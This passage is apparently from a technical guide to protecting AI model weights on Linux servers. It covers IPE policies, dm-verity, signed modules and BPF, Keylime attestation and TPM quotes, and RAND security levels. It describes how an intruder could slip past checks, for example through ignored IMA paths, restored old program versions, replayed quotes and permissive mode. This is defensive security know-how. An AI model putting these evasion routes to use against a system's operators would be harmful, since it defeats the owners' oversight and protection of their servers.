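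Schneier was initially surprised by the NSA's advice because the new algorithms have had less study and might be more vulnerable to AI. For kernel modules, an operator can avoid relying on either kind of algorithm alone by having the kernel require the distributor's appended RSA signature and an IMA rule require the operator's ML-DSA signature in the attribute. A forger would then have to break both.

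## IPE and signed kernel code: running only what comes from a verified image

With IMA appraisal, an operator has to label every file on a server, often tens of thousands of them. IPE instead allows or blocks files based on where they come from. For example, it can allow a program to run from a dm-verity image with a signed root hash but block an identical copy in a download folder.

IPE checks whether dm-verity or fs-verity covers a file. Those two verify the data, and IPE does no hashing itself. Developers at Microsoft wrote IPE, which has been part of Linux since version 6.12, released in November 2024.

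### Why the developers chose dm-verity

IPE's developers wanted a system that wouldn't run programs or read certain critical data files if anyone had altered them. According to the Linux kernel documentation, they compared dm-verity with a combination of IMA and EVM signatures and found two attacks that only dm-verity stopped.

One attack targets the data files. A server can't require a signature for everything it reads, because some files, such as logs, change too often to sign. The IMA policy therefore used SELinux labels to select the critical files. EVM protects a label against changes, but somebody who removes the disk can delete all of a file's extended attributes, including the label. The file then no longer matches the IMA rule, so the kernel reads it without checking it. On a dm-verity image, the hash tree also covers the attributes, so deleting them makes the read fail.

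The other attack uses a malicious disk. IMA hashes a program before it starts, but the kernel may fetch parts of the program from the disk later. The disk could return the genuine file for hashing and altered code afterwards. By default, dm-verity checks each block every time the kernel reads it from the disk. The attacker must control the storage itself, so this attack matters most on servers that use somebody else's disks, such as a cloud provider's network storage.

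dm-verity was also faster and simpler. It checks only the blocks that a program uses, while IMA has to read the whole file first. One signature covers an entire image, whereas the alternative needed an IMA signature and an EVM signature for each file.

The developers wrote IPE as a new module, even though IMA already had a policy language, because IMA didn't meet all seven of their requirements for the policy. For example, an operator had to be able to replace the whole policy in one step without a restart, withdraw approval from older software, and try out rules without blocking anything. Extending IMA would have meant large changes to code that many people already relied on. The developers also preferred to keep enforcement separate from measurement, for which their system already used IMA.

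### Where IMA is the better choice

IPE works best on machines with one fixed purpose, where the owner builds all the software. The Linux kernel documentation describes it as a long way from general-purpose use, partly because Linux packages usually have signatures but the programs inside them don't. IPE suits an inference server that runs the same image for weeks. On a research machine where engineers install Python packages every day, it would block each new compiled library until someone signed it or built a new image. IMA can handle such a machine with stored hashes or digest lists, or by only logging what runs.

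A typical IPE rule treats every program on an image alike, while IMA can apply different rules to different user accounts and records each file by name. IPE writes an audit message when it blocks an operation, and can also write one when it allows an operation, but it doesn't extend a PCR. An intruder with root may be able to delete those messages before anyone reads them.

A server that holds model weights can use IPE to block programs that don't come from a verified image and IMA to keep a log for a verifier. IMA can also log the root hash of each dm-verity device when the kernel sets it up, so the verifier can identify a whole image from one entry.

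### A policy for an inference server

An IPE policy is a plain text file, so the person who signs it can read what it allows. This one is based on the examples in the documentation:

```
policy_name=inference_server policy_version=1.0.0
DEFAULT action=DENY

op=EXECUTE dmverity_signature=TRUE action=ALLOW
op=EXECUTE fsverity_signature=TRUE action=ALLOW
op=EXECUTE boot_verified=TRUE action=ALLOW

op=KMODULE boot_verified=TRUE action=ALLOW
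op=KMODULE dmverity_signature=TRUE action=ALLOW
op=FIRMWARE dmverity_signature=TRUE action=ALLOW
```

`EXECUTE` covers programs and libraries, `KMODULE` covers kernel modules, and `FIRMWARE` covers device firmware that the kernel loads. `boot_verified` means a file belongs to the initial file system, which the boot loader has normally checked. The kernel goes through the rules from top to bottom and applies the first match, or the default if nothing matches.

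| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run a downloaded program in `/tmp` | Deny | `/tmp` has no dm-verity, and the file has no fs-verity signature |
| Load a library from the root image | Allow | The image has a signed root hash |
| Run the operator's serving program from a writable disk, with fs-verity and a valid signature | Allow | The `fsverity_signature` rule matches |
| Run an ordinary copy of that serving program | Deny | The contents are the same, but nothing verifies the copy |
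| Make memory executable that has no file behind it | Deny | Without a file, every property is false |
| Start a new kernel through kexec | Deny | No rule allows it |

An intruder might try to get around the refusal in `/tmp` by using the approved loader, the system program that maps other programs and their libraries into memory, to open the downloaded file. IPE refuses that as well, because it checks each file that a program maps as executable code. It also checks when a program maps a file as data and later makes that memory executable. IMA can't hash a file at that point, but IPE only has to look up the file's origin.

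Anonymous memory is memory with no file behind it. Programs that generate machine code as they run usually put that code in anonymous memory, and so do intruders who want to run code without saving a file. IPE can't distinguish between these two uses. Any rule that allowed anonymous memory would also allow unapproved files, because all of IPE's properties are false for both. An operator whose AI software compiles code at run time therefore can't use this policy unchanged.

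The fs-verity rule is the weakest of the rules for programs. As with IMA signatures, root can rename a signed file or bring back an old release with a valid signature. Root can also add its own key to the list of keys fs-verity uses, unless a start-up script has sealed that list. An operator who can put everything in the image should leave this rule out.

Old dm-verity images also keep their valid signatures, but an IPE rule can deny an image by its root hash, as long as that rule comes before the one that allows signed images. The operator has to list each vulnerable image, which is far less work than listing every vulnerable program.

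IPE's execution check, like IMA's, covers the Python interpreter but not the script it opens, so an approved interpreter can run an unapproved script. To prevent this, an interpreter can pass the script to the kernel with the `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` flag, which requests the execution check without starting anything. *Merge tag 'ipe-pr-20251202'* (Torvalds, 2025) added IPE support for the flag in Linux 6.19. IPE applies its `EXECUTE` rules to the script, and the interpreter must refuse to run it if the check fails. The policy above stops an intruder from running their own interpreter that ignores the flag, but an interpreter already on the image that doesn't use the flag can still run unapproved scripts.

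### Updating the policy and turning it off

The kernel needs a policy before the first program runs, but Linux developers discourage having the kernel read files from disk. An operator therefore compiles in a short boot policy, which needs to trust only the initial file system. A program in that file system mounts the root image, loads a longer policy that trusts the image, and activates it before handing over control. The longer policy should leave out the `boot_verified` rules, since the initial file system is empty by then.

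Even root can load a new policy only if it is signed with a key that the kernel trusts. The trusted keys include those compiled into the kernel, and two build options, on by default where the kernel supports them, add those in the secondary and platform keyrings. The kernel then also accepts policies signed with machine-owner keys, so anyone who enrols such a key can sign a policy that allows everything. An operator that compiles its own kernel should turn both options off.

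The version number prevents someone from going back to an older policy. Suppose version 1.0.0 allows too much and version 1.1.0 corrects the mistake. While 1.1.0 is active, the kernel won't activate 1.0.0, even though its signature is still valid. But the number resets to 0.0.0 when the server restarts, so an intruder who can run something early in the next boot can load 1.0.0 before the server loads 1.1.0.

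The documentation advises loading the current policy as soon as possible after a restart. The safest place to load it is the initial file system inside a signed unified kernel image. An operator that compiles its own kernel can probably also close the gap by giving the boot policy a higher version number, since the kernel compares each new policy's version with that of the active one. An older kernel image would still contain the older number, so a verifier should also check PCR 11.

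A bigger weakness is IPE's permissive mode, which logs violations but blocks nothing. This mode is useful for testing, but root can normally turn it on in a running server by writing to a special file, with no signature required and no change to the policy. The switch leaves an audit message. Writing to the file requires the `CAP_MAC_ADMIN` privilege, which SELinux or a similar system can withhold even from programs that run as root. Without such a restriction, IPE only delays an intruder who has full root access, though it still stops one with an ordinary account.

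### Signed kernel modules

A malicious kernel module can disable IPE, IMA and every other check on the server. Linux can verify a module's appended signature, but unless the kernel was built with a stricter setting, it still loads unsigned modules and only marks the kernel as "tainted". Adding `module.sig_enforce=1` to the kernel command line or enabling lockdown makes Linux reject unsigned modules.

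GPU drivers often weaken this protection. Many servers compile the driver themselves to match their kernel, then sign it with a machine-owner key whose private half is stored on the same disk. Anyone with root access can use that key to sign a malicious module. An operator should compile and sign the driver on a separate machine and deliver it as part of the image.

As with programs, an old driver with a known flaw still has a valid signature. The `KMODULE` rules in the example policy block such drivers by accepting only modules from the signed image, apart from those used during start-up. They also block modules that a program passes to the kernel from memory instead of from a file. Some tools load compressed modules that way, so the image should contain uncompressed modules or a kernel that can decompress them itself.

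### BPF programs and the dispute over Hornet

Root can also load code into a running kernel with BPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel, mostly to filter network traffic or monitor the system. The kernel first checks that each program stays within set limits, so it can do much less than a module. But a monitoring program can still read other processes' memory, which is enough to steal weights. The example policy doesn't prevent this, because IPE has no rules for BPF.

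Signing BPF programs is difficult because the bytes that reach the kernel differ from those the developer could have signed. Each kernel arranges its internal data slightly differently, so BPF tools adapt the program when they load it.

A solution by KP Singh entered Linux 6.18, as Alden (2025) describes in *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected*. The developer signs a small loader that is the same on every kernel:

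1. The kernel verifies the loader's signature and runs it.
2. The loader hashes the real program and its data, and compares the result with a hash stored in the loader.
3. If they match, the loader adapts the program to the kernel and loads it.

Blaise Boscaccy of Microsoft developed Hornet, a security module that has the kernel itself verify the program and its data. Its first version, quoted in *security: Hornet LSM* (sergeh, 2025), used signatures appended to files, much like those on kernel modules.

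Developers disagreed about whether a signature on the loader is enough. Alexei Starovoitov, a BPF maintainer, compared the loader to a self-extracting archive, whose signature covers everything packed inside it. James Bottomley objected that security modules have to approve the loader before it has compared any hashes, and so before the integrity check is complete. Moore (2026), in *-next status as at v7.1-rc6*, added that administrators would have to make sure every loader does its comparison correctly. Singh answered that a library maintained with the kernel generates the loaders. That answer is reasonable for loaders an operator builds, but less so for those a supplier provides without source code.

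Hornet reached linux-next, where developers test code meant for upcoming releases. The kernel documentation there already described IPE rules that would use Hornet's results. On 2 June 2026 Torvalds ordered Hornet's removal and wrote, "I'm not ever going to pull it". Two days later he explained that he couldn't judge between the two designs himself, so he had followed the BPF maintainers, three of whom had rejected Hornet.

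On 8 July, the BPF developers then accepted *Verify BPF signed loader at load time* (2026) into their development tree, making the change that Hornet's supporters had most wanted. With this change, the kernel checks one signature over both the loader and the data it will install, including the real program. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing*, the data must be in a frozen area that only this loader can use, so nobody can replace it after the check.

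The kernel still loads unsigned BPF programs by default. It records whether a program has a valid signature but leaves enforcement to a security module. *Signed BPF + IPE Policies* (Singh, 2026) proposed IPE rules for this in May, including one that denies every unsigned program, but IPE had no such feature as of November 2026. *Extending BPF Signing into an IMA Integrity Lifecycle* (Qiu, 2026) proposed using IMA instead. For now, an operator who wants to require signatures has to write the rule as a BPF program.

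That rule also has to specify which keys to accept. The process that loads a BPF program can supply its own key, in which case a valid signature proves nothing about who wrote the program. The new design therefore includes a BPF-only keyring, which start-up software fills and seals like the dm-verity keyring. When an operator enables this keyring on the kernel command line, the kernel stops accepting keys from the loading process. Root can't add keys to the keyring but can still delete the operator's keys, which blocks programs signed with them until the next restart.

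### Complete systems

Several Linux systems already come as verified images, but they differ in what they block by default.

Azure Linux with OS Guard comes closest to the example policy, because it uses IPE for its rules about which programs may run. During the preview, IPE ran in permissive mode, so a new program on a writable disk could still start, although dm-verity blocked altered system files.

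Bottlerocket, Amazon's operating system for running containers, has a dm-verity root file system and restarts the server if a block fails the check. It enforces SELinux rules that keep ordinary containers from changing the operating system, and its base image has no shell. Containers are on a writable disk that dm-verity doesn't cover, so an intruder who takes over a container can add programs to it, but altering the operating system is much harder.

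Flatcar, another container system, has a similar limit. Tal and Fromm (2023) explain in *Security Self-Assessment* that dm-verity protects the directory with the operating system's programs, using a root hash stored in the initial file system, but that users' own applications are explicitly out of scope. Updates arrive as complete signed images, and the maintainers keep the signing key in a hardware device that they use on an offline machine. Flatcar applies its configuration once, during installation, but an administrator can still change it later. The project also said in 2023 that Flatcar couldn't yet run in untrusted environments, so it relied on the operator to keep attackers away from the machine.

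Amutable Foundations, which opened sign-ups for a private preview in October 2026, goes further by including the configuration in the signed images. *Amutable Foundations is a Linux system with no SSH and no package manager* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes machines that also have no interactive shell, like those running Talos Linux. The only way to change a machine is to give it a new signed image. This removes the tools that an intruder with stolen credentials would normally use, although someone who exploits a flaw in a running service may not need them.

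Each Amutable machine also sends a signed report of its software and configuration during start-up and at regular intervals afterwards. A central service compares the report with what the machine should be running. If they differ, the operator can withhold database passwords and other secrets from the machine or keep it out of the cluster.

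## Remote attestation: how a verifier uses the measurements

The signed reports that Amutable's machines send are a form of remote attestation. A verifier checks a server's logs against the PCR values in the TPM's quote, then compares the log entries with a policy. Other systems act on the result, for example by withholding the key that decrypts a model's weights.

RFC 9334, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 2023, defines standard names for the participants in remote attestation. The table matches these names to their counterparts in Keylime, a widely used open-source attestation system for Linux. According to *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* (2024), MIT's Lincoln Laboratory originally developed Keylime.

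| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | In a Keylime installation |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Provides evidence about itself | The server, with its TPM and Keylime's agent program |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against a policy | Keylime's verifier |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | For example, a service that hands out decryption keys |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The TPM's manufacturer |
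| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved digests | The operator or the Linux distributor |

Keylime also has a registrar, which stores each server's TPM keys, and a tenant, a command-line tool for enrolling servers and setting their policies. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent runs on the untrusted machine. This is acceptable because the agent only passes on data that the TPM has signed or that the verifier can check against signed values.

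Keylime's *Attestation Security* limits the evidence to the firmware's event log, the IMA log and the PCRs. A server can pass attestation while an intruder changes the running kernel's memory, because none of these sources records such changes. In *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) warn that a clever attacker can exploit attestations that cover only a few components, and argue that reliable attestations need several layers of evidence.

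### Proving that a key belongs to a TPM

An intruder could create a signing key in ordinary software and use it to sign invented PCR values. The verifier therefore needs proof that the signing key is inside a genuine TPM.

Each TPM has an endorsement key (EK), a key pair whose private half stays inside the TPM. The manufacturer normally issues a certificate for the public half. An EK is usually a decryption key and can't sign quotes, so the TPM creates a separate attestation key (AK) for signing. The manufacturer's certificate doesn't mention the AK, so Keylime links the two keys when a server registers:

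1. The agent sends the registrar the public halves of both keys, along with the EK's certificate.
2. The registrar encrypts a random secret so that only this EK can decrypt it. The encrypted message also specifies the AK's name, which is a hash of the AK's public half and its settings.
3. The TPM decrypts the message, but releases the secret only if it holds an AK with that name.
4. The agent uses the secret to answer the registrar, which then accepts the AK.

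If an intruder tries to register a software key alongside a genuine EK, step 3 fails because the TPM doesn't hold that key. The settings in the name can restrict the AK. The TPM won't use a restricted key to sign a fake quote prepared by software, so even root can't get an invented PCR value signed.

According to *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023), Keylime accepts a TPM only if its certificate comes from a manufacturer on a list. The certificate proves who made the TPM but not which server contains it. An operator should record each server's endorsement key (EK) on delivery, or an intruder could register a different machine's TPM in its place.

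### One round with an unknown program

Suppose the verifier has already processed the three IMA entries from the earlier example and calculated 67 for PCR 10. An intruder with root then runs `/usr/local/bin/collect`, a program that copies files to another machine. IMA appends an entry for it, and the toy hash of that entry is 71. The next round goes as follows:

1. The verifier sends the agent a nonce, which is a random number used only once, and a list of the PCRs it wants. It also requests all IMA entries after the third.
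2. The TPM produces a quote and signs it with the AK. The quote contains the nonce, the list of PCRs, a single hash of their values, and the TPM's clock and restart counter.
3. The agent returns the quote, the PCR values, the firmware's event log and the new IMA entry.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It hashes the PCR values it received and confirms that the result matches the hash in the quote.
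5. It replays the firmware's log and finds only approved boot components.
6. It recalculates the new entry's hash from the file's digest and path and gets 71. It then continues PCR 10 from 67. The remainder of 6771 divided by 97 is 78, which is also the value that the TPM reported.
7. It looks up `/usr/local/bin/collect` in its policy, finds no approved digest, and marks the server as failed.

The log is genuine, but it contains something the policy doesn't allow. If the intruder had deleted the entry, the calculation would have stayed at 67 and the check would have failed at step 6 instead. An operator should treat these failures differently, because an unknown digest may come from an engineer's harmless script, while a log that doesn't match the PCR suggests tampering or a fault, such as the kexec problem in kernels before Linux 6.16.

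Programs keep starting during a round, so the log may contain entries newer than the quote. The verifier replays the log until the computed value matches the quoted value and leaves any later entries for the next round.

### Old quotes and the nonce

Without a nonce, an intruder could save a quote from before the break-in and send it again afterwards, and its signature would still be valid. The verifier prevents this by choosing a new random nonce for every round, which a quote signed earlier won't contain.

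Keylime's verifier normally contacts each agent at regular intervals, but Keylime also has a push mode in which the agent contacts the verifier. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37443 · Keylime · Keylime* (2026) describes a serious flaw in this mode. The verifier used a fixed nonce from its own source code, so an intruder with root could have the TPM sign a large stock of quotes while the server's record was still clean, then run anything and send the stored quotes one by one.

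Two default settings limited the damage, according to the security company Corgea. Keylime checks that the TPM's clock has advanced since the previous quote, so each stored quote works only once. It also requires the agent to report at least every ten seconds, so an intruder would need at least 360 stored quotes to hide for an hour. Checking more often doesn't prevent the attack, because the intruder can store more quotes. An operator that uses push mode should confirm that its version generates random nonces.

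The nonce field can also tie other data to a quote. In PRA-TLS, Sasaki and colleagues fill it with a single hash of both the nonce and the digest of an application's code. The TPM's signature then covers both, so the verifier can check that the digest belongs to this request.

### What happens after a pass or a failure

A failed check doesn't by itself stop `collect` or disconnect the server, so something else has to act on it. The most useful action is to refuse the server a key.

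Keylime can deliver keys through what SUSE (2025) calls secure payloads. The tenant encrypts a file, which might contain the key to the model's weights, with a random key K. It then splits K into two parts, U and V, such that

K = U XOR V

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. If K is 1101 and the tenant randomly picks 0110 for V, then U is 1011. Neither part alone reveals anything about K. The tenant sends U to the agent, while the verifier holds V and sends it only after the server has passed attestation. A server that fails never gets V, so it can't decrypt the file.

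An operator can instead keep the weights key in a separate key broker, which requires an attestation result before each release. In both designs, withholding the key protects the weights only if the server doesn't already have it. If the server passed attestation in the morning and `collect` runs in the afternoon, the key and the decrypted weights are already in memory. The operator then has to assume that the intruder has the key, re-encrypt the stored weights with a new key, and cut the server off.

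Attestation can also determine which servers get a workload identity, typically a certificate that a program presents to storage systems and other servers. A certificate that lasts an hour remains usable for up to an hour after the server fails attestation, unless the operator revokes it and every other machine checks for revocations. Shorter lifetimes reduce this period, but each renewal needs a new attestation result.

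Attesting at every connection would remove the delay, but it would make connections slow to set up. Sasaki and colleagues measured a median setup time of 1,301 milliseconds with PRA-TLS, against 2.8 milliseconds for an ordinary encrypted connection. The PRA-TLS figure includes evidence for the application, its host and a hardware-protected enclave, as well as 171 milliseconds for creating a new RSA key. Short-lived certificates are more practical for a service that opens many connections.

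Bolted, the bare-metal cloud system that Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues built around Keylime, also restricts network access. A newly assigned server starts in an isolated state called the airlock. If its firmware and boot software match the customer's list, it joins the customer's private network and receives the keys for network and disk encryption. Otherwise, it enters a rejected state. Assigning and setting up a server took about three minutes in total. Attestation had an effect of about 25% on that time, which the researchers considered modest.

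The customer can run the verifier instead of leaving it to the cloud provider. This matters for an AI company that rents GPU servers, because an insider at the provider could otherwise alter both a server's firmware and the list of approved firmware.

IBM applies a similar rule in its own cloud. According to Peters and Almasi (2021), hardware there must pass attestation before it can run any customer's workload, and the checks continue while it is in use.

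### How long an intruder has

In tests of Bolted, Keylime detected a violation on a running server in under a second, and the other servers had cut it off from the network in about three seconds. Those times don't include the wait for the next check, which depends on how often the verifier polls. If T is the time between checks, c the time for one check and r the time for isolation, an unapproved program can run for up to

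T + c + r

before the network blocks it. On average, the wait is half of T. With checks every ten seconds, one second to detect the program and three to isolate the server, the program has up to 14 seconds and about 9 on average.

A connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry 17.5 GB in 14 seconds. One of 100 gigabits per second can carry 175 GB, more than the 100 GB weights file in the earlier examples. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting how fast servers can send data out of the cluster. Such a limit doesn't stop an intruder who already has a copy of the encrypted file from sending out the weights key, which is typically 32 bytes long.

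Checking more often shortens the window, but a TPM chip is slow and has to handle both quotes and IMA's extensions. The window can't shrink to zero, because only enforcement stops a program before it runs.

An intruder can also try to erase the evidence before the next check. If the intruder restarts the server after `collect` finishes, PCR 10 and the IMA log both start again without the entry. The restart counter in the next quote will be higher, however, so the verifier can detect the restart even if everything else looks normal. An operator should investigate any unplanned restart, as well as any agent that stops answering, since root can stop the agent.

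### Sealing: a local alternative

A TPM can also control access to a key without a verifier, as it does for the disk keys tied to PCR 11. This method, called sealing, encrypts a secret so that only that TPM can decrypt it, and only while selected PCRs hold approved values. The server can keep the encrypted secret on its own disk.

Sealing works before the server has a network connection, so it suits the operating system's disk. For weights, it has disadvantages. If someone steals the whole server, it will start correctly and unlock its disk, whereas a verifier could refuse to release the key. Withdrawing approval from a vulnerable kernel also means changing the policy on every server instead of once at the verifier.

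A sealed key also can't usefully depend on which programs have run, because nobody can predict the final value of PCR 10. The best arrangement for a server that handles weights is probably to seal the disk key to the start-up PCRs and have a remote service release the weights key.

### Keeping the approved digests current

Most of the work in running a verifier is maintaining its reference values, the digests it accepts. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* describes a runtime policy that lists approved file digests and the paths the verifier should ignore.

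The quickest way to create a policy is to copy the IMA log of a clean test server. This omits every program that the test server didn't run, so a monthly maintenance task could make attestation fail weeks later. Hashing every file in the operating system's packages avoids that problem, but approves thousands of programs that the server never needs. A third option is to log each file's signature and accept anything signed with a trusted key. This requires the least upkeep, but a signature on an old, vulnerable version remains valid.

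A server that runs from a dm-verity image is easier to manage because the builder can generate the list of digests along with the image, and neither changes until the next release.

Updates cause false alarms on servers that install individual packages. Ruffin, Wang and colleagues examined this in a 2025 case study, *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice*, using Keylime and IMA in a simulated deployment. Sasaki and colleagues report that unexpected operating-system updates made healthy servers fail attestation in these experiments.

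Suppose a thousand servers install a security fix for a shared library overnight. When a service restarts, it loads the new library, IMA logs a digest that isn't in the verifier's policy, and the server fails attestation. If the operator isolates failing servers automatically, the update could shut down the whole cluster.

The remedy in the case study was to generate policies dynamically. An operator can do this by having servers install packages only from its own copy of the distributor's archive. When an update arrives, a program unpacks it, hashes the files and adds the digests to the policy before making the packages available to the servers. The old digests have to stay in the policy until every server has updated. The operator should then remove them, or the verifier will keep accepting the vulnerable version.

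### Programs that never reach the verifier

Sasaki and colleagues report that the case study also found five vulnerabilities that let an attacker avoid detection by IMA and Keylime. They say the generated policies mitigate these as well as the false alarms. In February 2025, Nicholas Wang of the University of Illinois, one of the case study's researchers, asked the kernel's developers about several gaps the team had found, only some of which better policies can close.

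One gap comes from ignored paths. Suppose the policy ignores `/scratch`, where engineers keep temporary files:

1. An intruder runs `/scratch/collect`. IMA logs it, but the verifier skips the entry because of its path.
2. The intruder moves the file to `/usr/local/bin` on the same file system and runs it again.
3. IMA still has its note that it measured this file, and the contents haven't changed, so it adds no entry for the new path.

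Until the server restarts, the verifier never receives an entry that it would reject. An IMA developer replied to Wang that IMA guarantees nothing about paths and is concerned with the data a program reads, wherever it comes from. That position is consistent, but Keylime's ignore list depends on paths, so an operator should ignore as few of them as possible, especially those where an intruder could save a program. With no ignored paths, the verifier would have rejected `collect` at step 1.

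Storing the evidence helps the operator find such programs later. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes a system that keeps the evidence from past checks so that an auditor can repeat them, with the same policy or a different one. If the operator removes `/scratch` from the ignore list and repeats last month's checks, the first run of `collect` now causes a failure. The auditor also doesn't have to assume that the verifier was working correctly at the time.

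Old versions of approved programs are harder to deal with. Suppose a server runs a vulnerable program in the morning and updates it at noon, and the log has an entry for each version. An intruder then puts the old version back at the same path and runs it. Wang said that in the team's tests, this never added a third entry, even when the restored version was a new file, because IMA by default doesn't log an entry identical to an existing one. Wang was replying to a developer who had pointed out that an update normally installs a new file, which IMA measures at first access. Wang agreed that this covers the update itself.

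A generated policy doesn't solve this, because even if the operator has removed the old digest, the only entry for it in the IMA log dates from the morning, when the program was still approved. The kernel build option that permits duplicate entries should make IMA log the old version again, but it wouldn't help with a moved file, which IMA doesn't measure a second time. Restarting the server after a security update is simpler. The log then starts empty, and if the old version runs again, IMA records a new entry that the updated policy rejects.

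The developers acknowledged the problem. One said IMA still needed a good way to detect a return to old versions, perhaps by recording outdated programs. Another said developers had discussed making IMA remeasure files after a set time, but nobody had submitted the code, and invited the researchers to submit it.

They were less concerned about programs in tmpfs, the in-memory file system that many IMA policies exclude. A tmpfs volume is empty when the server starts, so one developer thought its contents were a matter of protecting the running system rather than checking what it loads. The distinction matters little to an operator, because intruders typically break in while the server is running. Keylime's demonstration IMA policy also excludes tmpfs, so anyone who copies it should remove that line.

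Wang also asked about scripts, which IMA's execution rules miss when someone passes them to an interpreter, as in `python3 serve.py`. Logging every file that programs read would catch them, but the team expected this to be unmanageable and far too slow. They thought interpreters would have to signal to the kernel which files are code.

The developers pointed to the `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` flag, which had just entered Linux 6.14 and lets an interpreter request a check on a script before running it. They also pointed to an IMA patch, archived by Openwall (2024), that measures and appraises the script when the interpreter makes this request. Until the interpreter on a GPU server uses the flag, the operator has to cover Python code another way, either by keeping it in a verified image or by logging what the service's account reads.

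## GPU training and inference nodes: what gets checked and what does not

On a GPU server, the Linux kernel doesn't recognise scripts as programs. It also doesn't recognise code that AI software compiles while it runs, or code sent to the GPU, which Linux treats as data. How serious these gaps are depends on how much protection the weights need.

### What security standards require

RAND defines five security levels for organisations that hold model weights. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, and SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

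At SL3, the organisation keeps a read-only "gold image" of all software that affects the security of the weights, and frequently compares the software in use with it. The comparison detects altered files but doesn't stop them from running. SL3 also includes a blocklist of problematic software, but that wouldn't stop an intruder's own program.

SL3 even lets researchers run arbitrary code next to the weights if the server limits how much data leaves it. In RAND's example, the server returns at most 400 KB per hour, so copying a 100 GB weights file would take more than 28 years. RAND also suggests quotas of 1 GB per month for about 50 accounts. An intruder who controlled all 50 could copy a 1 TB model in 20 months, or in five months if they compressed it to a quarter of its size. RAND therefore recommends setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

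SL4 requires devices with access to the weights to run only trusted applications on an allowlist. A new application needs a thorough security review unless there is an important business reason to skip it. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software. SL4 also calls for a trusted execution environment (TEE), such as a confidential virtual machine, that runs only "prespecified and audited signed code".

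In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements for it. The draft places every system that needs direct access to the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of a network that has no outside connections. Software must be tested and signed before it runs there, and interactive coding environments are prohibited. AI-written experiments run on confined machines outside the enclaves.

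The example IPE policy would meet part of this requirement, because it too denies everything that no rule allows. But the draft also requires signatures on all code that runs on the GPUs, and IPE can't check those signatures.

### What developers have published

Anthropic's May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 protections describes "binary allowlisting" as a control for employee devices. It lets only approved programs run, which blocks "less sophisticated malware". Anthropic's security standard lists allowlisting among the measures for ensuring that only trusted code and hardware are used, but the report doesn't specify whether GPU servers enforce it.

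The report describes limits on data leaving the environments that hold weights. Anthropic hopes to make these limits low enough that an attacker would find it very hard to copy the weights before being detected, even after compromising its systems in other ways. An employee who needs access to the weights must also get a second person's approval.

Anthropic has since built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its production service come from a specific set of weights. The check could reveal a swapped model or altered output, but it wouldn't detect a program that only copies weights, because copying doesn't change the output. As part of this work, Anthropic began signing all internal traffic of tokens, the pieces of text that its systems exchange. The signatures have caught one rare, harmless fault. In October 2026, Anthropic added security goals for its own data centres and for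 servers that it runs without a cloud provider's virtualisation.

Confidential computing protects a program's memory from the machine's host. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes between the model's owner, the user who supplies data and the company that provides the servers. According to Irregular, the security company that co-wrote it, attestation lets these parties confirm that the code handling the weights and data won't copy or leak them. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs inference in a confidential virtual machine and verifies that machine with Intel's attestation service.

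In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the SL5 draft's lead author estimated that most leading AI companies had roughly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. She noted that this isn't publicly stated. If the estimate is right, most of these companies had not yet reached the level at which RAND requires an allowlist.

### The software on a node

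A node is one server in a cluster. Its software comes from many suppliers, and most of their signatures aren't in a form that the Linux kernel can check.

| Software | Usual source | Usual signature |
|---|---|---|
| GPU driver modules | Distributor's package, or compiled on the server | On each module |
| GPU driver libraries, such as `libcuda.so` | Driver package | On the package |
| Container images | Online registry | On the image, if at all |
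| PyTorch and CUDA libraries | Python packages in the container | None that Linux can check |
| Python source code | Container or shared storage | None that Linux can check |
| Management agents | Vendor's package or container | On the package or image |

CUDA is NVIDIA's system for running general calculations on GPUs. Its driver includes Linux kernel modules and libraries that ordinary programs load. Programs in a container use the host's copy of these libraries, which the container software makes available to them, so an operator has to verify the libraries as part of the host's image.

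A tool outside the kernel normally checks a container image's signature when the server downloads the image or the cluster software schedules a container. Once the files are unpacked, root can alter them without affecting that signature. Similarly, an installer can compare a downloaded Python package with a published hash, but Linux doesn't check the installed files against that hash afterwards. Mounting container layers through dm-verity lets the kernel detect later changes in both cases.

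Research clusters often keep Python environments on a network file system so that every node uses the same versions. dm-verity can't protect these shared folders because it works on disk images. NFS, a common network file system, doesn't support fs-verity or carry the attribute that holds IMA signatures. The example policy therefore makes IPE block every compiled library in a shared NFS folder. IMA can log the libraries but may miss changes that another machine makes.

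Management agents start containers, monitor GPUs or look for intruders, and often run as root. If an agent updates itself, IPE blocks the new version until the operator adds it to the image. Agents that accept remote commands are a bigger concern, because someone who controls the central service can have an approved agent run any other approved program with any options they choose. Every file still passes its check.

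### Code compiled while the server runs

PyTorch, the most widely used software for building and running AI models, has a function called `torch.compile` that makes models faster. It often uses Triton, a language and compiler for GPU code. The first time a program runs the compiled model:

1. PyTorch records the model's operations and generates source code for them, in Triton for the GPU and usually in C++ for the processor.
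2. An ordinary C++ compiler turns the C++ code into a shared library in a cache folder, by default under `/tmp`.
3. Triton compiles the GPU code and saves it in a cache. It also compiles small C libraries that help Python send the code to the GPU.
4. The program maps the new libraries into its memory and runs them.

The last step looks the same to Linux as an intruder loading a library they have just written to `/tmp`. The example IPE policy denies both loads because neither file comes from a verified source. IMA appraisal also denies both if its policy requires signatures, but it allows both if the policy accepts plain hashes, which the kernel can store itself.

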